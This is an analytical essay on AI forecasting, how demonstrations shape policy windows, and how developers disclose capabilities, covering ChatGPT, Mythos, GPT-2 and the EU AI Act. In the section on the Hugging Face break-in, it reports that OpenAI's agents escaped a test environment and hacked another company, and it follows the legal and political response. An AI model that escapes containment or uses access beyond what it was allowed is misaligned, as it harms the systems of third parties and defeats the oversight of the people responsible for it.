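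Someone who becomes more frightened of AI after a demonstration isn't obviously a better judge of it than they were before. Carlsmith concedes that a person with a fear of flying shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they know they will panic on board. He says whether to trust one's later self is a judgement call, but he generally trusts his own because it has more information. That is reasonable when people can question a system themselves. A staged demonstration makes an ability vivid but adds very little information, so a strong feeling after one deserves less trust.

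Some predictable increases in worry are reasonable. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, a person in a boat thinks there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 percent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill, so the risk of death is 8 percent. If a sign that would rule out a waterfall fails to appear, the risk rises to 10 percent. Raising the estimate to 50 percent at that point would be unreasonable.

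The 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys was not necessarily a mistake of this kind, because researchers had a reason to revise their forecasts. As the blog Planned Obsolescence pointed out in 2023, respondents in 2022 had expected AI to take years to manage tasks such as writing a school history essay, but language models could do them within months.

Forecasters can also work out in advance how much a result should change their estimates, so that they don't overreact when it happens. In a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), METR, a research group that tests AI models, asked experts and superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) how particular results would change their estimates of the chance of a threefold speed-up in AI progress. If AI beat human researchers at month-long projects, the median expert would put the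 chance at 20.5 percent and the median superforecaster at 18 percent. Neither group thought it would learn much from AI beating people at the day-long tasks in the RE-Bench benchmark, because many already expected that by 2027.

### Forecasts and results since 2021

Jacob Steinhardt's group at Berkeley built MATH, a benchmark of problems from high-school mathematics contests. In August 2021, when the best program solved 6.9 percent of them, Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt 2022) describes the contest, in which forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks at the end of June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question.

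The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament covered a much wider range of dangers and technologies. Its 169 participants were a mixture of specialists and superforecasters. Rose Hadshar and the institute report that they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their numbers over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions whose answers were known by 2025. One was whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for high-school students, by 2025.

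Newer records include a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest and the Forecasting Research Institute's continuing panel. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews the AI Digest survey. Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, has published his own forecasts. Two of the questions are about FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems with known answers. Another is about METR's "time horizon", the length of software tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert, that a model can complete 80 percent of the time.

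| Question | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57.1% | About 68% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance | Won in July 2025 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | Tournament experts, 2022 | 8.6% chance | Won in July 2025 |
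| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd, August 2025 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May |

Hypermind's forecasters were not alone in underestimating AI progress. Steinhardt had found their predicted score for 2025, just over 50 percent, surprisingly high, but a model reached it three years early. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, which made their forecasts look worse. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast had no such limit. It gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score in 2026 would be higher than the one AI reached in 2022.

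The size of the miss on MATH depended partly on luck, because the record score came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the best score would have been about 7 percent, and the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic. A forecast for a single date is a poor test of judgement, so it matters that they also missed on MMLU.

The Olympiad result alone can't prove the superforecasters wrong, since they gave it a 2.3 percent chance. But they also did badly on the tournament's other AI benchmarks. Across four results, they had given what happened an average probability of 9.7 percent, compared with 24.6 percent for the experts. Better language models contributed to all four results, so the misses count as closer to one miss than to four.

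The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did. Assuming that current trends would continue gave more accurate predictions than the individual forecasters did, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly.

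Some forecasters improved after the first surprise. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for the following June, and both results landed near the middle of his range. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did slightly better, but that Hypermind's forecasters missed badly on MMLU again. Epoch AI found that the AI Digest respondents had done well on most benchmarks for 2025 but were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Some of them had not extended the existing trend, and others had expected AI companies to keep quiet about high scores that might worry people.

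### Readings before and after an event

Very few forecasts come from the same people both shortly before and shortly after a demonstration. The institute's 2022 tournament looks promising because participants stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, ChatGPT came out on 30 November, and a follow-up survey ran from November to February.

Only one of the questions Hadshar compares had the same wording both times: whether the world economy would, in some year before 2100, produce at least 15 percent more than in any earlier year. The superforecasters' median probability rose from 2.75 to 3 percent. The experts' median fell from 16.9 to 10 percent, but ten experts answered the first time and 58 the second, so the fall may not reflect a real change in opinion. ChatGPT evidently didn't cause a large rise in forecasts on this question. It may still have changed forecasts on other questions,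 and some people may have answered the follow-up before its launch.

Forecasters who follow AI closely had already shortened their timelines before ChatGPT's launch, so they learned less from it than the public did. Before the end of October 2022, one tournament team noted that Metaculus's forecast date for artificial general intelligence had moved 15 years earlier in recent months, after a series of new language and image models.

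Individual researchers' published forecasts moved in both directions in 2025 and 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports starting the year with a 25 percent chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and lowering it to about 15 percent after GPT-5 came out. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, on the same organisation's blog, reports a move back up in 2026. The writer gave little weight to one or two models beating expectations, since some releases are bound to be better than average. But the next models also beat expectations, even after the writer had adjusted for the earlier ones, and that justified a larger change.

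*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. On 2 April, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date was mid-2028, compared with late 2029 three months earlier. Anthropic announced Mythos five days later. By August the forecasters' dates had moved only slightly earlier, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The forecasters had changed their method, so the dates aren't fully comparable, but Mythos seems to have made little difference to people who already expected very fast progress.

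### Jumps in scores and jumps in awareness

A sudden change of belief might reflect a sudden change in what AI can do. AI Impacts has studied such jumps in the history of technology by extending the earlier trend and calculating how many years of progress at the previous rate a new result represents. It found ten events, including the invention of nuclear weapons, that clearly represented more than a century of progress on some measure, and 53 smaller or less certain jumps. The researchers examined cases where they suspected a jump, so these counts don't show how common jumps are, but the method is still useful for assessing AI demonstrations.

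The biggest jump in the best MATH score and the biggest jump in public awareness of AI happened at different times. In June 2022, the score rose by more than 40 points in one step. There was hardly any earlier trend to extend, but the result came three years ahead of the Hypermind forecast. The public barely noticed. ChatGPT caused an enormous jump in awareness five months later, although it did little better than earlier models on standard benchmarks. In the year to June 2023, which included both ChatGPT and the much stronger GPT-4, the best MATH score rose by less than 20 points.

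A steady improvement in ability can produce a sudden jump in score on a test that gives no credit for partial answers. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 80 percent of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 11 percent of the time. If its reliability per step rises to 95 percent, it will solve the problem about 60 percent of the time.

The same check makes Mythos look less abrupt than the reaction to it. When the Forecasting Research Institute's panel began its survey on 20 April 2026, the longest measured time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR put Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes, about twice as long. Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated in April that time horizons were doubling about every four months, so Mythos represented about four months of normal progress. It was further ahead of the trend on the AI Security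 Institute's hacking tests, so how abrupt it looks depends on the measure.

The Forecasting Research Institute panel's forecast was too low mainly because it assumed a slowdown. The panel predicted a rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December, which means doubling about every seven months. At the rate Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated, the figure would be around six hours, which is what Todd predicted. The panellists could have given a higher number by using that rate, without foreseeing Mythos.

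### Overreacting

Forecasters have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks more often than they have overestimated it, but both errors are easy to make. Someone who learns only that forecasters have been too slow may conclude that every impressive demonstration brings human-level AI much closer. People who drew large conclusions from the driverless vehicle races and from Watson made this mistake.

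The rule behind Carlsmith's argument provides a rough test for overreaction. The test squares each change in a forecast, written as a fraction, and adds up the squares. For a consistent forecaster who starts at probability p, the total should on average be no more than p × (1 − p), however many times they revise. For someone who starts at 25 percent, this limit is 0.19. The Redwood researcher's fall from 25 to 15 percent added only 0.01 to the total. Somebody who jumped from 25 to 65 percent after one headline and back again after the next would have a total of 0.32. Anyone can exceed the limit once through bad luck, but a person who does so repeatedly is overreacting to news.

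### Five steps applied to a Millennium Prize problem

On 8 September 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow. How much should this have changed someone's beliefs about AI?

The first step is to write down, before the event, how likely it is and what one will believe if it happens and if it doesn't. Several people had written down a probability. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or help to solve one, by 2040. That is about 6 percent a year if the chance is the same each year. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of a solution by the end of 2027. He also reports that in December 2024 the median AI researcher in a large survey did not expect AI to solve a problem of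 this kind until about 2054. The solution therefore surprised most of those who had made a forecast, and it was reasonable for them to revise their beliefs a lot.

Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* uses an example about nuclear escalation to show why the absence of an unlikely event is weak evidence that it can't happen. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives an event a 2 percent chance on each of three occasions while the other says it can't happen. If it fails to happen all three times, the probability of the first theory drops only from 50 to 48.5 percent. The result is almost the same for a year in which AI had a 6 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem and didn't. Sceptics who pointed out in August that AI had never solved one therefore had very little evidence on their side. A success was strong evidence against them, because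 it would have been very unlikely if they were right.

The third step is to separate what is possible from what is in wide use. In 2023, Open Philanthropy published an analysis of AI forecasts on Metaculus, which found that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, including, to a lesser extent, economic ones. Todd notes that most forecasters rightly expected little effect on employment and economic output by 2026. The Navier–Stokes solution was expensive and built on mathematicians' earlier work. In September it was reasonable to conclude that AI could contribute to solving problems this difficult, but too early to conclude that an ordinary mathematician could use it to do the same.

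Forecasters can then check whether the trend gave any warning of the event. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026. Todd admits he had expected a wider gap between solving problems with known answers and having new ideas, so a high benchmark score did not by itself imply that a Millennium problem was within reach. But anyone still using forecasts from 2025 should have revised them during the spring and summer, which would have left less to revise in September.

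The last step is to look again after some months, or sooner when progress is this fast. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, made predictions about AI in 2026. Planned Obsolescence (2026) reports that the ones about software already seemed much too conservative a month later. For Navier–Stokes, three months settled some of the doubts. By December, AI models had solved hundreds of other problems, mostly at low cost, and had helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Anyone who had cautiously treated the September result as one expensive success should by then have revised their beliefs further. But the proofs didn't show how soon AI would be equally useful in sciences where nobody can check an answer by computer.

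## How demonstrations open opportunities for policy

Governments rarely legislate for an advance in AI beforehand, even when forecasters see it coming, because too many other problems compete for their attention. A famous demonstration can make AI a higher priority for a while. What governments do during that time depends a great deal on which proposals people have already written.

### Kingdon's windows and Birkland's disasters

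John Kingdon, who studied American health and transport policy in the 1970s and 1980s, argued that problems, proposals and politics mostly develop separately. Officials' attention shifts from one problem to another. Specialists spend years refining proposals, often before anyone in power wants them. Elections, lobbying and the public mood determine whether politicians have a reason to act. Major change becomes possible when a problem has officials' attention, a proposal is ready and politicians have a reason to act, all at the same time. Kingdon called this a policy window, and wrote that once one opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch" (quoted in Cairney 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*).

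On this account, governments can decide quickly only because other people have already spent a long time drafting proposals. The policy window soon closes, and the people who succeed are those who have a workable draft ready and know whom to give it to. Citing later research, Cairney warns that policymakers often choose measures too vague to carry out, and that in Canada, elections seem to have opened windows more often than anything else.

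Thomas Birkland, another political scientist who studied how disasters affect politics, defined a potential "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals possible harm to a particular place or community, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. Learning of it together should help those who want change, because established interests have no time to prepare a response. Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can predict whether an event will have much effect. Many don't, according to *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which he co-wrote. Public and press attention rises at once but lasts only as long as they focus on the disaster and the recovery. A single event is often not enough, and windows tend to open after people have experienced the same problem several times.

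The oil tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground off Alaska in March 1989, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. The spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock, according to the publisher's description of Birkland's *After Disaster*. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power were already polarised. School shootings often lead to no new law. DeLeo and colleagues explain that on such divisive issues, each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the others.

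ChatGPT's launch fits only part of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and widely known, but its potential harms were not concentrated in any one place or community. It was also the first of many releases. In that respect AI is closer to a pandemic, which DeLeo and colleagues treat as a different kind of event because worrying signs build over weeks or months.

### Government action after ChatGPT

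Accounts of how governments responded to ChatGPT usually feature four measures. Texts from before its launch on 30 November 2022 help show which measures the launch sped up and which would probably not have existed without the excitement that followed.

| Measure | Text before the launch | What followed | Likely effect of the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Draft AI Act, April 2021; member states' proposals from November 2021 | Parliament's version, 14 June 2023; final deal, 8 December 2023 | Made existing plans stricter |
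| China's rules on generative AI | Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force March 2022; rules on synthetic media, issued 25 November 2022 | Draft, 11 April 2023; in force 15 August 2023 | Sped up the next in a series |
| US executive order on AI | Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, October 2022; drafts of a risk management framework | Signed 30 October 2023; revoked 20 January 2025 | Added a new duty for the largest models |
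| Bletchley summit on AI safety | One sentence on the long-term risk in Britain's 2021 AI strategy | Announced June 2023; held 1–2 November 2023 | Created it |

The EU's original draft of the AI Act regulated uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, rather than the models behind them, so it didn't fit a model with thousands of possible uses. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that the campaign group Future of Life Institute and others pointed this out in August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which was chairing the member states' negotiations, suggested treating general-purpose AI separately, and France pursued the idea in 2022. Ministers approved a text with some duties for providers of general-purpose AI on 6 December 2022, only six days after ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT can't have been the reason for those duties.

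In June 2023, after ChatGPT's launch, the European Parliament added tiered duties for "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many purposes. The final deal took 36 hours to negotiate, according to *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024). Under the deal, all providers must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most capable models must also test them and report serious incidents. The ministers' earlier text had left most details for the Commission to settle later, so the EU would very likely have regulated such models without ChatGPT, but more lightly.

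Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, but Uuk stresses that people had already noticed the gap. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute and helped shape the provisions, so he has an interest in showing that the warnings came early, though the dates support him. Both accounts can be true, since officials could have known about the gap and still been surprised when a hundred million people started using a product it left uncovered.

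China acted fastest. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI less than five months after ChatGPT's launch. It could build on its synthetic media rules, issued five days before the launch, which already covered software that generates text and holds conversations. The regulator later softened the draft, which would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was truthful. In the final version, it asked them to take effective steps to improve the data's accuracy.

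More of the American order was new. The 2022 blueprint was voluntary and mostly concerned discrimination, privacy and automated decisions. The order required companies to report safety test results for any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Because President Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act of 1950 and not through new legislation, President Trump could remove it without Congress less than fifteen months later.

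The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of a government doing something it had not planned. A British policy paper of July 2022 proposed leaving AI mainly to existing regulators. Less than a year later, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, was inviting other countries to discuss catastrophic risks. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that Britain changed its approach in response to a perceived crisis after the model releases of late 2022 and early 2023. GPT-4 and the open letters about AI's dangers were part of that crisis, so ChatGPT was not the only cause of the change.

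Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed a declaration at Bletchley, but it did not bind them to anything, which fits Cairney's warning about vague measures. Britain set up a testing institute at the same time, which later tested Mythos and has mattered more than the declaration.

### Tests of the window account

Scholars have tested parts of this account, with mixed results. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer studied the stories about AI in European Parliament documents from 2020 to 2024, including who appeared as heroes and beneficiaries. These stories hardly changed after ChatGPT's launch, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German internet research centre CAIS. Throughout the period, the documents expressed confidence that politicians could govern AI effectively and called for coordinated regulation.

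The Parliament changed its legal text in 2023 but kept the same general story about AI. This counts against the idea that ChatGPT changed how the Parliament understood AI. It counts much less against Kingdon, who expected people to attach arguments they already had to whatever problem came along.

Researchers also disagree about who benefited. Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2025), in *Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing*, apply Kingdon's framework and conclude that ChatGPT was a focusing event that gave large technology companies more power. Their later article, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), describes companies that influence problems, proposals and politics at once, whereas Kingdon thought most lobbyists could only wait for a good moment. Unlike an oil company after a spill, an AI company that alarms legislators with its product benefits, because it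 becomes the expert they need to consult.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) reports that technology companies had privileged access to senior policymakers late in the negotiations and, with support from major member states, pushed to limit the rules on foundation models. The observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, so it was unlikely to conclude otherwise. The companies were only partly successful, since the final act kept binding duties for these models. The Future of Life Institute had been arguing for its own position since 2021, which suggests that being ready helped campaigners as well as companies.

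### The Hugging Face break-in

In all these cases, governments were responding to what AI could do and to harm it might cause later. They had an actual incident to respond to after 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models.

The political response built up over several months. By 11 September, senators from both parties had sent OpenAI separate demands for information, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). On 29 September, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit meritless. The next day, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on "rogue AI" (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From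 Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Its chairman, Josh Hawley, said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. Altman had testified in May 2023, when the subject was what ChatGPT might lead to, and had recommended a licensing agency.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also sued OpenAI. He argues that the company misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a "public nuisance", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified.

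OpenAI had called the incident "unprecedented", but Bonta calls it "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Disputes over whether an event was foreseeable are common after disasters. DeLeo and colleagues note that if people accept an event as unforeseeable, blame shifts from human failings to chance. Demonstrations seldom cause such disputes, because nobody has yet suffered a loss.

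### Harm and capability

In the first months after the break-in, legislators did not respond more strongly than they had to the demonstrations. Trump signed an executive order on testing new models eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, but more than four months after the break-in, Congress had not passed the most ambitious bill that followed it. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a president can sign an order alone, while legislation can take much longer. The EU agreed on its rules a year after ChatGPT's release, and the law that followed the Exxon Valdez spill took seventeen months.

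Harm opened a route through the courts that capability alone had not, because an injured company, an advocacy group or an attorney general can sue over harm under existing laws. The incident also shifted the question from what developers should do before releasing a model to who should pay for harm afterwards. Hawley's answer was "if you break it, you pay for it". He had introduced a bill on liability for AI products with the Democrat Dick Durbin a year earlier, so he already had a proposal that the incident could help advance, much as Kingdon would expect.

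The break-in has more in common with Three Mile Island than with the Exxon Valdez. The damage was inside a company's computers, where cameras couldn't film it, and senators were already divided. At the hearing, some worried that slowing AI would give China the lead. An attack that closed hospitals would probably get a stronger response, but we can't tell from the Hugging Face case how much stronger.

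### The superintelligence bill and the polls

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the most drastic proposal so far. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and prison sentences of up to 20 years. The break-in may have helped with the timing, but the main idea was older, since a public statement had called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also mentions calls from industry and government for a pause, and AI had helped to solve a Millennium Prize problem earlier in September. With so much happening at once, nobody can isolate the effect of the break-in.

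The bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much weaker rules, according to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Trump was also resisting calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of AI companies.

The public shared Sanders's concerns much more than Congress did. In a poll that AP-NORC published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But people who think AI is moving too fast may not support prison sentences for developers, or care enough about the issue to change their vote. The polls also don't show whether the break-in made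 people more worried, because neither has a comparable result from just before July.

Broad public support does not always lead to legislation. In the United States, universal background checks for gun buyers have had more than 90 percent support without becoming federal law, and public interest generally fades within a month of a mass shooting, according to the textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Interest in AI may last longer because new models keep appearing. Elections can also open a policy window without any new event. In November 2026, the month of the midterm elections, Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

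### Legislating quickly

If a demonstration opens only a brief opportunity for policy, it helps to draft measures before there is demand for them. South Korea was able to announce an AI fund two days after AlphaGo's match partly because officials had been preparing for months. A common objection to legislating soon after a demonstration is that alarmed legislators write rules for the particular system that alarmed them.

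The rules on computing power are a good example. The EU's act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The threshold made sense in 2023, when outside estimates put GPT-4 at about twice that figure. But at the end of 2024 DeepSeek's V3 nearly matched the leading American models and still fell below both thresholds, since its training took about a third of the calculations in the EU's and a thirtieth of those in Biden's order. The EU had partly allowed for this, since the Commission can change the threshold or designate a smaller model individually.

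The Sanders–Casar bill may have a similar weakness. Its summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Existing models arguably do that already, and the magazine Reason objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. The summary also gives "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" as an example of a capability the new agency would remove, but OpenAI's agents had already carried out such an attack two months earlier.

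Laws written in calm periods can also become outdated. The Commission drafted its AI Act in 2021, before any famous chatbot had caused alarm, and the draft was still suited to the AI of its time. Alarm in 2023 helped to correct it. Rules with a fixed technical definition seem to become outdated most quickly, whether or not they were written in response to alarm.

The EU responded by putting general duties in the act and leaving the details to a code of practice that officials can update more easily. Nearly a thousand participants helped to draft the code, which came out in July 2025. But the code is voluntary, and Uuk acknowledges that critics reasonably ask whether it can be relied on for so much. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

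Measures that give governments staff, information and the power to test models are probably the safest to prepare in advance, because they depend least on which system creates the opportunity. The American testing office outlasted the Biden order, and Britain's institute was already at work when Mythos appeared. But such bodies can lack the power to stop the dangers they measure. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but the Commission's powers to fine companies and remove general-purpose models from the market took effect only on 2 August 2026. By then ChatGPT had been available for three years and eight months, and companies whose models were on sale before August 2025 still had another year to comply.

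## Who is shown new capabilities, and when

Officials can prepare for a new AI capability only once they know about it, and the developer usually decides when they find out. Capability disclosure is when a developer tells or shows outsiders what its system can do. Developers have several options between keeping a system secret and launching it to everyone.

| Option | Effect on beliefs | Effect on safety | Effect on competition |
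|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Outsiders judge by older systems and rumours | Outsiders can neither misuse the system nor find its faults | Rivals learn little unless staff talk |
| Paper only | Specialists revise their views, but few others notice | Outsiders can criticise the method but not try the system | Rivals can copy the method |
| Private briefing | A few officials revise their views | Officials can prepare, but rely on the developer's account | Rivals learn little at first |
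| Restricted release | The public relies on what selected users report | Defenders get a head start | Partners gain an advantage, and rivals learn what is possible |
| Independent testing | People who trust the testers accept their verdict | Testers find some faults before release | Rivals learn little if testers keep secrets |
| Full launch | Anyone can check | Real use exposes faults, but attackers get access too | Rivals hurry to respond |

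Developers often combine these options. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's first match secret for three months and then published a paper. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected organisations and government testers while withholding it from the public. Some options are also easier to reverse than others. Meta took its Galactica demo offline after three days, but a company that lets people download a model can't get the copies back.

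### GPT-2 in stages

The first large test of a delayed release began on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI published a paper and a small version with 124 million parameters, but held back the full version, with 1.5 billion, because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam. The company released larger versions in May and August and the full model on 5 November.

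OpenAI used the nine months to collect evidence. In a Cornell University survey, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version released in August, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's text. In November, OpenAI said it had found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2.

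The delay probably doesn't explain this. Two Brown University graduates had rebuilt the full model with about $50,000 worth of computing and put it online in August, so anyone who wanted to misuse it could have started more than two months before OpenAI's release. Few people seem to have done so, although convincing fake text is hard to notice. That October a Harvard student, Max Weiss, tested the danger by submitting 1,001 comments written by GPT-2 to a US government consultation on health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of all comments, and people could not reliably tell them from human ones. Weiss then told the agency.

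The feared misuse came later, with better models. In May 2024 OpenAI said it had disrupted five covert influence campaigns that used its systems, and that none had gained much of an audience by using them.

OpenAI now treats its cautious release of GPT-2 as an example of a policy it has outgrown. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the decision as "outsized caution" relative to the system's apparent power. An earlier wording, quoted in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called such caution "disproportionate". Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that OpenAI had released GPT-2 gradually and shared what it learned at each stage. According to Fortune (2025), he also thought the new post inclined OpenAI to release models unless there was incontrovertible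 evidence of immediate danger. Brundage was defending his own work, but it is unfair to judge the 2019 decision only by how things turned out, because nobody knew in February 2019 how many people would try to misuse the model.

### The argument for gradual release

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". It argued that releasing each model as it was developed would give people time to try the technology, adapt the economy and write rules while the stakes were fairly low. OpenAI calls this policy iterative deployment, and a later post added that developers learn about misuse and faults from real use. The policy assumes that progress is continuous, so that one model's faults are a guide to the next model's. A sudden jump in abilities could make those lessons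 useless.

Developers can sometimes learn from real use without a public launch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that was at first available only for limited internal use. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had missed, so the company paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use. OpenAI presented this as support for iterative deployment. The episode is good evidence for trying a model in real work before trusting test results, but it doesn't show that OpenAI should have released the model to the public.

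Society can adjust only if people outside the company find out what is coming. The response to ChatGPT supports this part of the argument. Governments tightened existing plans and set up testing institutes in the year after its launch, when chatbots could do much less damage than the models of 2026.

### Claude's delay and the race between companies

Critics reply that a launch also pushes rivals to hurry, as ChatGPT's did with Google. Anthropic had a first version of its chatbot Claude in 2022 but didn't release it until March 2023. That month the company said it had first used Claude for safety research, and began offering it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

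In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for Georgetown University's research centre CSET, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner treat this delay as a "costly signal". Even a careless company would promise to be careful, but one that gives up customers and publicity to do so is more likely to mean it. On their reading, the delay showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to set off. Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time, and Altman reportedly complained about the report shortly before the board briefly dismissed him as chief executive that November.

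Hardly anyone outside the industry knew in 2022 that Claude existed, so the signal could reassure few people. It also couldn't hold back other companies. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because executives feared a rival would release a chatbot first. Anthropic's restraint may therefore have gained very little time.

Anthropic still defends itself this way. In October 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, listed the delay of Mythos among decisions that had cost the company money and improved safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the costs were substantial but thinks other legitimate considerations compelled several of the decisions. If the company had little choice about a decision, that decision is weak evidence of its intentions.

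An early launch gives society more time to prepare if it brings forward the start of preparation by more than it brings forward the dangerous ability. Suppose that without the launch, people would start preparing in year eight and the ability would arrive in year ten, giving them two years. A launch in year five makes them start then. If it also spurs rivals enough to bring the ability forward to year nine, people have four years to prepare. If it brings the ability forward to year six, they have only one year.

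Nobody has measured either effect well, but the effect on rivals is probably greatest when a launch reveals something they didn't know was possible or didn't know customers wanted. By 2026 the leading companies were already racing, so another slightly better chatbot was unlikely to make them hurry much more. The argument for holding back a new kind of ability is stronger.

### Choosing which results to show

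A developer sees all its own results, while outsiders mostly see those it publishes. Impressive results attract customers and investors, so developers have an incentive to publish them, especially when they are about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic applied to do in October 2026. That month Google announced that Gemini 4 Carbon had topped a benchmark index, but nobody outside the company could use the model yet, which Mowshowitz (2026) complained about in *AI #192*. Readers could form a view of which company was ahead before anyone outside Google could look for the model's weaknesses.

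GPT-2's announcement shows how to discount a selected result. Its most famous sample was a fluent news story about scientists discovering English-speaking unicorns, and OpenAI noted beside it that the model had needed ten tries. The table applies Bayes' rule for a reader who initially thinks GPT-2 is equally likely to have a success rate of one in two or one in ten at writing a good story. It treats the tries as independent.

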